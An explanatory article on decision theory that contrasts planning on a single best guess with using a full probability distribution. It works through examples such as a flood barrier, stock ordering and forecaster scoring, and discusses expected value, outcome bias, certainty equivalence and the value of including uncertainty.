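# Point estimates and probability distributions in decisions where some scenarios matter more than others

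## Best guesses, distributions and stakes

A forecast can be a point estimate or a probability distribution. A point estimate is a single number or scenario that represents an uncertain quantity, usually its mean, median or most likely value (the mode). "Twelve millimetres of rain tomorrow" is a point estimate. A distribution assigns a probability to every possibility, such as a 40% chance of a dry day, 35% of light rain and 25% of heavy rain. Point estimates are shorter and easier to plan around, but they leave out unlikely possibilities, and some decisions matter most if an unlikely possibility occurs. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, offers ways to tell when this omission leads to a worse choice.

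A scenario is one way the uncertain matter could turn out, described in enough detail to determine what each available action would achieve. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, "heavy rain during the walk" is a scenario. The payoff of an action in a scenario is the value of the result, so the walker's payoff from taking the umbrella in heavy rain is the value of arriving dry minus the nuisance of carrying it.

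An action's influence in a scenario is the difference in payoff between taking it and taking the alternative. Installing a smoke alarm has a lot of influence if the house catches fire while the family is asleep, and almost none if there is never a fire. An action can also have little influence in a very bad scenario. A fire that starts while everyone is on holiday may destroy the house just as thoroughly, but the alarm makes no difference because nobody is there to hear it.

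An action's expected value is the sum of its payoffs across all scenarios, each multiplied by that scenario's probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of a prize worth 200 has an expected value of 2.

### What is most likely, and what to do

What will probably happen and what to do about it are different questions, as an umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker puts the chance of rain at 60%. She values being dry with free hands at 10, being dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, and getting wet at 0. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

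Now suppose she minds the rain less, so that the three results are worth 4, 2 and 8 to her. She still ranks them in the same order, and rain is still 60% likely. But taking the umbrella now gives her 4, and leaving it gives her 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Her best guess about the weather was "rain" both times. The only change was in how much she stood to gain or lose in each scenario, which no weather forecast includes.

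(The numbers measure value to the person, which need not track money. The same encyclopedia entry recounts an example of Daniel Bernoulli's from 1738, a ticket costing 9,000 ducats with an even chance of winning 20,000. A rich man can sensibly buy it. A pauper can't, even though the average winnings exceed the price.)

### A town before the flood season

The umbrella case is a close call, but the gap can be much wider when one action does all its good in an unlikely scenario. In a constructed example, a town puts the probability of a mild flood season at 60%, a moderate one at 30% and a severe one at 10%. It can afford either to repair its roads or to put up a barrier for that season only, and the two cost the same. Repairing the roads is worth 2 units of value to the town in any season. The barrier is worth 50 in a severe season and nothing in a mild or moderate one, when the river wouldn't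 reach it.

| | Mild (60%) | Moderate (30%) | Severe (10%) | Probability-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of road repair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff of the barrier | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Influence of the barrier (barrier minus roads) | −2 | −2 | +48 | +3 |

Two councils with the same beliefs about the river can make different choices. A council that plans for its best guess looks only at the mild column, where repairing the roads is worth 2 and building the barrier is worth 0, so it repairs the roads. A council that uses the whole distribution builds the barrier, because the barrier's expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5, compared with 2 for the roads.

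The bottom row of the table gives the same answer by comparing the two options in each scenario. Compared with the roads, the barrier leaves the town 2 worse off in a mild season, 2 worse off in a moderate one, and 48 better off in a severe one. Weighting these differences by their probabilities gives −1.2 − 0.6 + 4.8 = +3. This sum is the expected influence of the barrier, and it always equals the difference between the two expected values (here 5 − 2). The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed essentially this comparison in 2008 under the name "relative expected utility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), he wanted a rule for certain infinite games in which the ordinary expected values don't exist. With a finite list of scenarios, his rule and the ordinary one agree.

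Working with influence makes it possible to ignore any scenario where the two actions do equally well. Suppose the council remembers a fourth possibility, a flood high enough to pour over the barrier and wash away the new road surface too. This would be the worst season of all, but it would not affect the choice between barrier and roads. It would matter to a different choice, such as whether to buy insurance.

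The table assumes that the town's choice doesn't affect the probabilities. That is a safe assumption about a river, but less so about an opponent who watches what the town builds.

### Why go by the average

In any season, the barrier yields a gain of either 50 or nothing, never the average of 5, so a council could reasonably ask why it should care about that average.

One answer appeals to the long run. If the town faced the same choice in a great many independent seasons, its average gain per season would very probably be close to the expected value, so the policy with the higher expected value would very probably gain more. Ten seasons are too few for that, though. The roads would bring in 20, and the barrier would beat that if there were even one severe flood, but there is a 35% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) of having none. Over a hundred seasons, the barrier falls behind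 less than 1% of the time. So the argument is strong if the town makes the same choice a hundred times, but rather weak if it chooses only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection along with some others: people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and the outcomes of repeated choices are often not independent.

The other main answer does not rely on repetition. It starts from conditions on preferences that each look reasonable, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Mathematicians and economists, beginning with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of such conditions chooses as though maximising expected value on some scale of value. Critics dispute the conditions, including one that lets a chooser ignore scenarios in which two options give the same result.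 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that many people's preferences between gambles violate this condition, and that some philosophers defend such preferences as rational.

Maximising expected value is still the usual standard despite this. The hardest disputes are about infinite stakes, or probabilities so tiny that some philosophers would round them down to zero. A 10% chance of a flood is far from either extreme. Risk aversion is a more ordinary worry, and here it probably favours the barrier. The 50 arrives in the season when the town is poorest, so the barrier works like insurance.

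### Judging the barrier afterwards

In nine seasons out of ten, the river will stay low, the potholes will still be there, and the barrier will look like a mistake. The council can answer that it had to choose between a sure gain of 2 and a one-in-ten chance of 50 with no control over the season, and that a low river doesn't change what those options were worth when it decided. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who made the general point in 1984 that a judgement of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome."

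People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the stated odds were the same. The sample was small, and each student saw both versions, so some remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues fixed both problems in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) by showing each of 692 people only one version. The effect was larger, at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes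 should not count.

Some evidence suggests that a similar bias affects people before they know the result. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people worked harder to improve their chances of success when those chances were high, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that a forward-looking version of the same bias explains this. If they are right, a council may shy away from the barrier partly because its members can already picture the meeting.

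Outcomes have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can fairly count against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, since it suggests that the odds were worse than anyone admitted. Results can also help correct the probabilities for next time. One quiet season is almost no evidence about whether severe floods have a 10% chance each season, but thirty in a row would be considerable evidence that the chance is lower, because at 10% a run like that has only about a 4% chance.

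The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *What is a good forecast?* (1993), separates three ways in which a forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster believes, it can match what then happens, and it can benefit the people who use it. In the flood town, the single answer that is most often right brings less benefit than a forecast that gives probabilities. A forecaster who announces "mild" every year is right in 60% of seasons, more often than with any other single answer, and the council responds by repairing roads. If the forecaster instead announces the probabilities, 60%, 30% and 10%, and the council acts on them, the town gains an average of 3 more units a season. Decision analysts call this kind of gain the expected value of including uncertainty.

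### The coronavirus in February 2020

The best-known recent statement of the difference is *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2020). It answers a common complaint that the American media and the experts they relied on had done a terrible job of predicting the pandemic. Despite the title, Alexander concludes that the best predictive institutions available got it wrong, because the scale of the outbreak was hard to foresee. On 20 February, he reports, the "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had picked out for their accuracy gave only a 3% chance of 200,000 or more cases within a month, and there were that many. The stock market had reached a record high on 12 February.

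He blames people for how they responded to the uncertainty. They took "this probably won't be a disaster" as a reason to carry on as normal until someone proved otherwise. He asks journalists what chance of disaster they had in mind when they reassured readers. If it was 10%, he says, the headline should have been that there was a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic. He argues that quarantine and social distancing would have been worthwhile if they had a 10 or 20% chance of averting catastrophe.

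Alexander's models of good conduct are people who didn't claim any special foresight. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and urged readers to stock up on essentials. As a prediction this was wrong, but Alexander thinks the advice was exactly right. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned early about the coronavirus. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, quoting an official projection of a million cases when the eventual total was about 30,000. He doesn't hold that warning against her, because a warning, much like a flood barrier, can be justified even if the disaster doesn't happen.

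Alexander's most direct evidence is a survey about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them), which he once ran on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Frequent users of the forum, many of whom had paid for cryonics in advance, put the chance of success at 12%. A control group with no interest in it said 15%, so greater optimism can't explain the difference in behaviour. Alexander thinks the control group rounded 15% down to "no", while the forum users weighed a 12% chance against the cost. That is plausible, but the forum users may just have wanted a second life more, and he concedes there are other complications.

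His argument is weaker on the pandemic itself, because he offers no record of what probability editors or officials had in mind in February. The 10 and 20% are suppositions, and the only contemporary figure he gives for the outbreak is 3%. (That figure covered a single month, so the same forecasters may have put the chance of an eventual disaster higher.) He makes a good case that a modest probability would have justified action, but he doesn't establish that many people had such a probability in mind and ignored it. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both failures in himself. In January and February he listened too little to sensible people who were worried, and when he did listen, he "didn't sufficiently act on it."

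A 2020 UnHerd article discussing Alexander's argument quotes a forecaster named Liptay, who would tell a government to prepare for the "95% outcome" instead of the 50% one. This is a sensible correction to complacency, but as a general rule it replaces one point estimate with another. Whether a government should prepare for the 95% outcome also depends on what the preparations cost and how much they would help.

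The forecast still matters when the reasoning is careful. In the flood town, the barrier is the better choice when 50 times the probability of a severe season exceeds 2, so the probability must be above 4%. If the true probability is 10% but the forecast is 3%, a council that reasons correctly will repair the roads when it should have built the barrier. Had the barrier been worth 500 in a severe season, 3% would have been more than enough to justify building it. Whether 3% would have justified closing things down in February 2020 depends on the costs and benefits of doing so, which Alexander doesn't quantify.

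## Testing whether one number would lead to the same choice

Many choices are the same whether the chooser uses one number or a full distribution, and a short test can identify them.

1. Find the best action on the assumption that the point estimate is correct.
2. Find the best action in each scenario that has a real chance of happening.
3. If the same action wins every time, take it and stop.
4. Otherwise, use the whole distribution to work out the expected value of every available action, and take the highest.

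In the flood town, the roads are the better choice in a mild or moderate season, but the barrier is better in a severe one. This disagreement at step 3 means the council can't yet tell whether the point estimate gives the right answer, so it has to go on to step 4.

Step 4 has to cover every action, including those that aren't best in any scenario. The walker from the umbrella example gets 5 with an umbrella whatever the weather. Without one, she gets 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. Suppose she also owns a light raincoat, worth 4 in rain and 9 in dry weather. The raincoat is never the best choice if she knows the weather, since the umbrella is better in rain and going without either is better in dry weather. But with a 60% chance of rain, the raincoat's expected value is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, compared with 5 for the umbrella and 4 for going without either.

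### When one action wins in every scenario

Stopping at step 3 relies on the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. In his 1954 example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if the Democrat won, and also if the Republican won, so he should buy now and doesn't need a probability for either result. Savage admitted that decisions are seldom this easy.

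(The disputed condition about ignoring scenarios in which two options tie is a stronger, formal version of the same principle. Someone who rejects that condition can still accept step 3, which only tells people to take an action that nothing else beats in any scenario.)

Savage's principle fails if the action changes the probabilities. A cyclist might reason that locking her bicycle is useless if a thief is going to take it and wastes a minute if no thief is, so she should never lock it. She mistakenly treats theft as a fixed fact, when the lock makes it less likely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and later the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed that the principle holds only if the choice doesn't affect the event.

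### When payoffs follow a straight line

One number can also be enough when different actions are best in different scenarios. Suppose a commuter can buy a monthly pass for 60 or pay 3 for each trip, and she thinks 10, 15 and 50 trips are equally likely. Single tickets are cheaper in two of the three scenarios. But their cost is always 3 times the number of trips, so their expected cost is 3 times the average number of trips, or 3 × 25 = 75. This is more than the pass costs, so she should buy the pass.

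In general, if an action's payoff is c + kx, where x is the uncertain quantity and c and k are fixed, its expected payoff is c + k × (the mean of x), which depends on no other feature of the distribution. The point estimate therefore has to be the mean. The commuter's median is 15 trips, which would cost 45 in single tickets, so using the median would lead her to the wrong choice.

Expected value often depends linearly on a probability. The barrier's expected value, for example, is 50 times the probability of a severe season. If the council trusts two advisers equally, and one puts that probability at 5% and the other at 15%, it can use 10% and ignore their disagreement. Official guidance often urges risk analysts to describe how uncertain they are about their probabilities. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* questions this advice because such descriptions often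 have no value for the decision. They have none here, because the barrier is the better choice at both 5% and 15%. If the advisers had said 2% and 18%, the barrier would still be the better choice given what the council knows now, but finding out which adviser was right before building would be worth 0.5 units on average, since the roads are better at 2%.

Payoffs that look like straight lines often aren't straight over their whole range. A bakery may earn the same amount on every loaf, but its earnings stop rising with demand once the oven is full. The same problem arises in linear programming, a standard method for planning with straight-line costs and limits. Madansky's *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* (1960) gives conditions under which a planner can replace an uncertain limit with its average and still get the right expected cost, and it gives bounds on that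 cost for other cases.

### When losses grow with the square of the error

Suppose a gardener wants her greenhouse to be at 20 degrees in the morning. Without heating, it is equally likely to be at 10 or 16 degrees, and she has to choose how many degrees to add the evening before. Her loss is the square of the error, so being off by 4 degrees is four times as bad as being off by 2, and too hot is as bad as too cold.

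Call the heat she turns out to need x (10 or 4 degrees), its mean μ (7 degrees) and the heat she adds a. The error x − a is the same as (x − μ) + (μ − a). Squaring this and taking the average gives

E[(x − a)²] = E[(x − μ)²] + 2(μ − a)E[x − μ] + (μ − a)²

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. The middle term is zero, because x is on average exactly μ. The term before it is the variance of x, a measure of spread that the gardener can't change. That leaves (μ − a)², which is smallest when a = μ. So she should add 7 degrees. She will be 3 degrees out either way, for an expected loss of 9. If the unheated temperature were 4 or 22 degrees instead, she should still add 7, though her expected loss would be 81. The extra uncertainty makes her worse off but doesn't change what she should do.

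Economists call this property certainty equivalence. According to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Certainty Equivalence*, Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) established it for problems with a series of decisions. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) showed that, under certain conditions, a planner's best first action is the same as it would be if every uncertain quantity equalled its mean. The result covers only the first action, since later ones can depend on what the planner has learned by then.

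The usual conditions for one number to lead to the same choice as the full distribution are that losses are quadratic (they grow with the square of the error), the system responds linearly, and the uncertainty is additive, meaning that it shifts the result up or down without altering what the action does. Lecture notes by Bricker apply this idea to a factory choosing its output and workforce. Hansen and Sargent explain in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that a planner can solve the problem as if the future were known and then put in the best forecasts. They found that a planner who distrusts the model can separate the two steps in a similar way, but has to use different forecasts.

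Certainty equivalence breaks down when the planner is unsure about the effect of the action itself. Suppose each notch on the gardener's heater adds either 0.5 or 1.5 degrees, with equal chance and regardless of the weather. A notch adds 1 degree on average, so planning on averages means setting the dial to 7. But each extra notch now also widens the range of possible temperatures. If she sets the dial to P, her expected loss is

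(7 − mP)² + s²P² + 9

where m is the average effect of a notch (1) and s² is its variance (0.25). The loss is smallest at P = 7m/(m² + s²) = 5.6. Her expected loss there is 18.8, compared with 21.25 at a setting of 7. She should deliberately aim low, for an average of 18.6 degrees.

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied this problem for governments that don't know exactly how strongly an economy will respond to their policies. He found that their best policy differs significantly from what would be best under certainty. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends his analysis over time and finds that a gradual response is generally best. However, caution isn't always right. If the heater tended to be stronger on cold nights, turning it up would help offset changes in the weather, and the best setting would be higher than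 5.6.

### The flaw of averages

Suppose a builder has two crews working at the same time, and the job is finished when both are done. Each crew will take 4 or 8 weeks, independently and with equal chance. The average is 6 weeks per crew, so a plan based on averages would schedule the finish for week 6. However, there is a 25% chance that both crews take 4 weeks, and otherwise the job takes 8. The expected finish is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 weeks. The chance of finishing by week 6 is 25%, and with ten crews it would be less than one in a thousand.

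This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If a function f curves upwards or has an upward kink, E[f(x)] is at least as large as f(E[x]). If f curves downwards, the inequality is reversed. The function that picks the later of two finishing dates has an upward kink, so the average finish can't be earlier than the finish calculated from the average dates, and here it is a week later.

Sam Savage, Leonard's son, renamed the inequality the "flaw of averages" in a book for a wider audience. *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (Savage, 2026) sums up its consequences as everything being "Behind Schedule, Beyond Budget, and Below Projection". This slogan is too sweeping. If the two crews were racing to make the same repair and only one had to finish, the expected finish would be week 5, a week ahead of the plan.

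A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. Say the job pays the builder 10 after his costs, with a penalty if he misses week 6. Planning on averages, he expects to keep all 10 and takes the job, but he has a 75% chance of missing week 6. If the penalty is 8, his expected profit is 10 − 0.75 × 8 = 4, so he is still right to take the job. If the penalty is 16, he can expect to lose 2 and should turn it down.

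Health agencies face a version of this problem when they decide whether to pay for a new treatment. They often consider its cost per quality-adjusted life-year, meaning a year of life scaled by how healthy it is. In *How Uncertainty Matters Under Risk Neutrality*, Glynn and Lomas (2023) explain that calculating this cost from average inputs usually underestimates it, and that the error grows with the uncertainty. An agency that cares only about total health, and doesn't dislike risk itself, can therefore have good reason to be less willing to approve a more uncertain treatment. It may also have reason to wait for more research if approval would commit money it can't recover. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how many approvals it would change.

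### The expected value of including uncertainty

The decision analyst Max Henrion introduced a measure of what a point estimate costs in his 1982 doctoral thesis. The expected value of including uncertainty, or EVIU, is

EVIU = E[V(b, x)] − E[V(a, x)]

Here V is the payoff of an action when the uncertain quantity turns out to be x. Action a is best if x equals the point estimate, and action b has the highest expected payoff. EVIU can't be negative, because no action has a higher expected payoff than b. EVIU is 3 for the flood town. For the builder, it is 0 with the smaller penalty and 2 with the larger one.

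Morgan and Henrion (2012) observe in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, a book chapter first printed in 1990, that people find it easy to praise awareness of their own ignorance but harder to keep it in mind when making practical decisions. Henrion's standard example, in *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, is a traveller deciding when to leave home for a flight. If the traveller assumes each part of the journey takes its median time, they should leave 80 minutes before departure, but they would then have about a 50% chance of missing the plane. With the uncertainty included, the best time to leave is about 110 minutes before departure.

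Another version of the problem treats missing the plane as equivalent to losing about 400 minutes. The drive takes about 60 minutes, the walk from the car park takes about 10, and the traveller has to be at the gate about 30 minutes before departure. A traveller who ignores the uncertainty leaves 100 minutes before departure, with an expected loss of 313.7 minutes. The best choice is to leave 140 minutes before departure, which reduces the expected loss to 151 minutes. The EVIU is the difference, 162.7 minutes. These figures imply that the traveller would miss the plane a little over half the time by leaving 100 minutes ahead and about 3% of the time by leaving 140 minutes ahead.

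But few people would leave with no margin. A traveller who adds half an hour out of habit would leave 130 minutes ahead and get most of the benefit without any calculation. EVIU measures the loss to someone who takes the point estimate literally, so it overstates the loss to anyone with a sensible rule of thumb.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives an engineering example with the same structure. It compares three imaginary protection systems that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. Their average strengths are 10, 12 and 14, and the average load is about 8. None of them fails at those averages, so a planner who used only averages would buy the cheapest. But the load sometimes exceeds the strength. With expected damage included, the total costs are 18.31, 15.84 and 17.12 million euros, so the middle system is best.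 Choosing it over the cheapest saves an expected 2.47 million euros, which is the EVIU.

### What perfect information would add

The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the expected gain from learning the truth before choosing. The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed it in the 1960s. A council that knew what kind of flood season was coming would repair the roads in nine seasons out of ten and build the barrier in the other. Its expected value would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8, compared with 5 from always building the barrier, so the EVPI is 1.8.

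Perfect foresight would therefore add less than the town already gains by using its probabilities. According to *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009), EVPI is the most that anyone should spend on gathering information. Any real study would probably be worth much less to the council, because none will tell it exactly what the weather will do. Straub and colleagues recommend leaving out randomness that nobody can reduce and estimating the value of resolving each remaining uncertainty.

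Either EVIU or EVPI can be larger than the other. Leaving the raincoat aside, the walker whose best guess is rain has an EVIU of 0, because she already takes her umbrella, which is also the right choice on the full distribution. If she knew the weather, she could leave the umbrella behind on dry days and average 7 instead of 5, so her EVPI is 2.

For the opposite case, suppose a parcel will arrive on Monday or Friday, with equal chance. The customer can have it left with a neighbour, which is worth 8 to her, or stay at home on Wednesday, the only day she can take off. Staying at home would be worth 10 if the parcel came that day and nothing otherwise. The average delivery day is Wednesday, so if she plans for the average, she will stay at home on a day when the parcel can't arrive. The neighbour is the better choice in both real scenarios, so perfect information is worth nothing to her, but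 the EVIU is 8. The test has to include the real scenarios as well as the point estimate, because an average can describe a situation that will never occur.

*A Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Framework for Environmentally Sensitive Oil Spill Response* (2025) reports a similar result for a model of oil-spill response in the Arctic. Planning for all five scenarios scores 35% better than planning for their average, while the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is approximately zero. *Building Conflict Uncertainty into Electricity Planning* (2019), a case study of South Sudan, warns that decisions made without regard to uncertainty can perform poorly even when EVPI is low. An analyst who calculates only EVPI, finds it small and uses the average could therefore make a serious mistake.

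Both of these works come from operations research, the mathematical study of planning, where the usual measure is the value of the stochastic solution, which is the EVIU when the point estimate is the mean. *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems* (2020) calls it the expected cost of ignoring uncertainty. Calculating it exactly requires the full analysis, which already gives the planner the better plan. Birge, in *The value of the stochastic solution* (1982), partly addressed this problem by showing how to bound the value using smaller problems.

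Planning for every scenario instead of the average can bring a very large gain. In *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience*, Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues (2026) modelled flood protection for 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes in Texas. They compared a plan based on each building's average flood depth with a plan based on every storm scenario. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with the two columns of expected losses calculated from the savings and percentages they report.

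| Budget | Expected loss, average-depth plan | Expected loss, all-scenario plan | Saving from using all scenarios | Further saving from perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 766 | 556 | 210 | 121 |
| 300 | 766 | 202 | 564 | 22 |
| 600 | 766 | 10 | 755 | 10 |

(At a budget of 50 million, the two savings come from slightly different settings of the model, but this makes little difference.)

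Extra money does not improve the average-depth plan, probably because average depths are small and little further protection soon looks worth buying. If a nursing home is under nine feet of water in one storm out of 27 and dry in the others, its average depth is four inches, and a very low wall looks sufficient. Under the all-scenario plan, more walls remain worth building, and by 600 million nearly everything is protected, so there is little left to learn. The model assumes that no building has flood protection yet and that any water above the wall closes the building completely. Both assumptions probably make the dollar figures too high.

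### Units

Unless the payoffs are in a fixed unit such as money, an EVIU of 3 does not show whether the gain is large, though it is not meaningless. A scale of value of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern described has no natural unit, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the council multiplied all its payoffs by ten, the EVIU would go from 3 to 30 and every decision would stay the same.

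Comparisons on the same scale are still meaningful. Repairing the roads is worth 2 to the town, so using the whole distribution is worth one and a half road repairs, whatever the unit. Whether the EVIU is zero doesn't depend on the unit either. Percentages are less reliable because they depend on where the scale starts. In Texas, the saving at the largest budget is 99% of the average-depth plan's expected loss. If the model had also counted a billion dollars of damage that no wall could prevent, the same saving would be about 43% of the expected loss.

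A result in money is easier to use, and Straub and colleagues see the ability to state information values in euros as an advantage. But an average in euros can mislead anyone whom a large loss would ruin, as with Bernoulli's pauper. A town in that position could instead work out the most it would pay to have the barrier rather than the road repairs. The answer would be in money, but it would depend on the town's wealth, and a poor town might give a low figure simply because it had little to spend.

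## Choosing which single number to use

Sometimes a person has to choose a single number, as when a budget form has one box for next year's sales or a shop orders milk. The best number depends on the loss function, a rule for how bad each error is. The gardener needed the mean because her losses grew with the square of her error. Someone with the same beliefs but different losses may need a different number.

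### Three best guesses from the same beliefs

Suppose three colleagues are waiting for a building permit and agree on how long it could take. They think the wait is equally likely to be more or less than 10 weeks, and as likely to be over 20 weeks as under 5. Their distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The distribution has a median of 10 weeks and a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 1.

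The mode of this distribution is 10/e, or about 3.7 weeks. The mean is 10 × e^0.5, or about 16.5 weeks, because the small chance of a very long wait raises it. A client who asks each colleague for a best guess may hear 3.7, 10 and 16.5, and wrongly conclude that they disagree.

If the loss is the size of the error instead of its square, the best guess is the median rather than the mean. Raising the guess by a small amount increases the error by that amount if the permit arrives before the guessed date, and reduces it by the same amount if the permit arrives after. Raising the guess therefore lowers the expected loss as long as the permit is more likely to arrive after the guessed date than before it, which stops being true at the median.

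The mode suits someone who cares only about being right or wrong, but "right" needs a tolerance, because nobody can expect to guess a waiting time exactly. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) explains that the best guess is then the midpoint of the interval, of the allowed width, that is most likely to contain the outcome. This midpoint approaches the mode only as the tolerance shrinks. For the permit, the best guess is 3.8 weeks with a tolerance of one week either way, and 6.2 weeks with a tolerance of five. If "right" means within a factor of two, as some researchers have proposed for predictions of how long patients will live, the best guess is 10 weeks.

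| Loss | Best single number | For the permit (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the error | Mean | 16.5 |
| Size of the error | Median | 10 |
| Any miss equally bad, tiny tolerance | Mode | 3.7 |
| Each week too low costs nine times as much as each week too high | 90% quantile | 36 |
| Size of the error as a share of the actual wait | Median after giving short waits extra weight | 3.7 |
| Size of the error as a share of the guess | Median after giving long waits extra weight | 27.2 |

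The largest of these numbers is almost ten times the smallest, although the beliefs behind them are identical.

### The stocking problem

The 90% quantile in the table comes from a rule that businesses use to decide how much to stock. Sam Savage (2002), in *The Flaw of Averages*, describes an imaginary company that sells a perishable antibiotic. The boss wants a forecast of demand. His product manager offers a distribution, but he replies, "Give me a number!" The manager gives him the average, 5,000 units a month, and the company stocks that amount. Savage thinks this is the wrong amount, but whether he is right depends on the costs of stocking too little or too much.

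Let s be the cost of being one unit short and w the cost of having one unit left over. Suppose the company already stocks q units and is considering one more. The extra unit saves s if demand exceeds q, and wastes w if it doesn't. So it is worth adding as long as

s × P(demand > q) > w × P(demand ≤ q)

where P stands for probability. As q rises, the left side falls and the right side rises. The company should stop when they are equal, which happens when

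P(demand ≤ q) = s / (s + w)

The best stock is therefore the quantile given by the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs.

Suppose demand follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1,000, a missing unit costs 9 and a surplus unit costs 1. The company should stock the 90% quantile, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, or about 6,280 units. This reduces its expected cost from about 3,990 a month to about 1,755. It will have to throw some of the drug away in nine months out of ten, and the boss may see this as poor planning.

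The gain is smaller when the two costs are closer together. In *The DNA of Supply Chains*, a chapter of Savage's later book, each surplus unit costs $50 in spoilage and each missing unit costs $150 in air freight. The rule now gives the 75% quantile, or about 5,670 units with the same assumed spread, and the expected cost falls by only a fifth. If the two costs were equal, the best stock would be 5,000 units, because the mean of a normal curve is also its median. The boss therefore needs to know both costs, as well as the distribution, to judge his stock.

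(Savage notes that management scientists call this the newsboy problem, after someone who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many will sell.)

Savage also gives a case where the costs were far from equal. In 1997, the US Weather Service forecast that the Red River in North Dakota would crest at 49 feet, and officials in Grand Forks planned around that figure. The river rose above 50 feet and broke through the dikes, causing $2 billion in damage. Savage says 49 feet was an average. If so, and if the crest was about as likely to be higher as lower, defences that could hold back only 49 feet had roughly an even chance of failing. That risk would be acceptable only if a flood cost the city about as much as making the dikes somewhat higher.

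### Scoring the forecasters

The choice of loss function also matters when comparing forecasters once the outcomes are known. Gneiting shows this by simulating an asset whose value is usually small but occasionally jumps, with a long-run average of 1. Three forecasters each predict the next day's value 100,000 times. The statistician knows exactly how the simulation works and always predicts the true mean for that day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

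Gneiting scores them with four common measures, on which lower scores are better. He also adds a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who knows as much as the statistician but changes his forecast to suit each measure.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ actual value | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
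| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the original three, the statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist, who knows nothing about the next day, narrowly beats her on absolute error and easily beats her when the error is measured as a share of the actual value. The optimist wins when the error is measured as a share of the forecast. The statistician reports the mean whatever the measure, which may be a mistake. For absolute error she should have reported the median, which is a little less than half the mean.

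The third measure, usually called the absolute percentage error, is especially easy to exploit. A forecast that is too low can't be out by more than 100% of the actual value, but one too high can be out by any multiple of it. Mr. Bayes gets his score of 1.00 by forecasting one ten-billionth every day, which is useless to anyone who wants to know what the asset will be worth. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses and organisations, from 1995 to 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure.

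He advises telling forecasters in advance either how their errors will be scored or which summary of their distribution to report. If they are to report a summary, the score must be consistent for it, meaning that no other report has a better expected score, whatever the forecaster believes. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median. For a quantile, the score can weight each unit of overestimate and underestimate differently, as the antibiotic company's costs do.

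A summary of a probability distribution is elicitable if some score makes it the forecaster's only best report. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the variance isn't. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a quantity will be 0 and another is certain that it will be 10. Both distributions have a variance of 0, so a score that elicited the variance would have to make 0 the best report for both forecasters. A third forecaster thinks 0 and 10 are equally likely. Her expected score for any report is the average of the other two's, so 0 must be her best report as well, even though her variance is 25.

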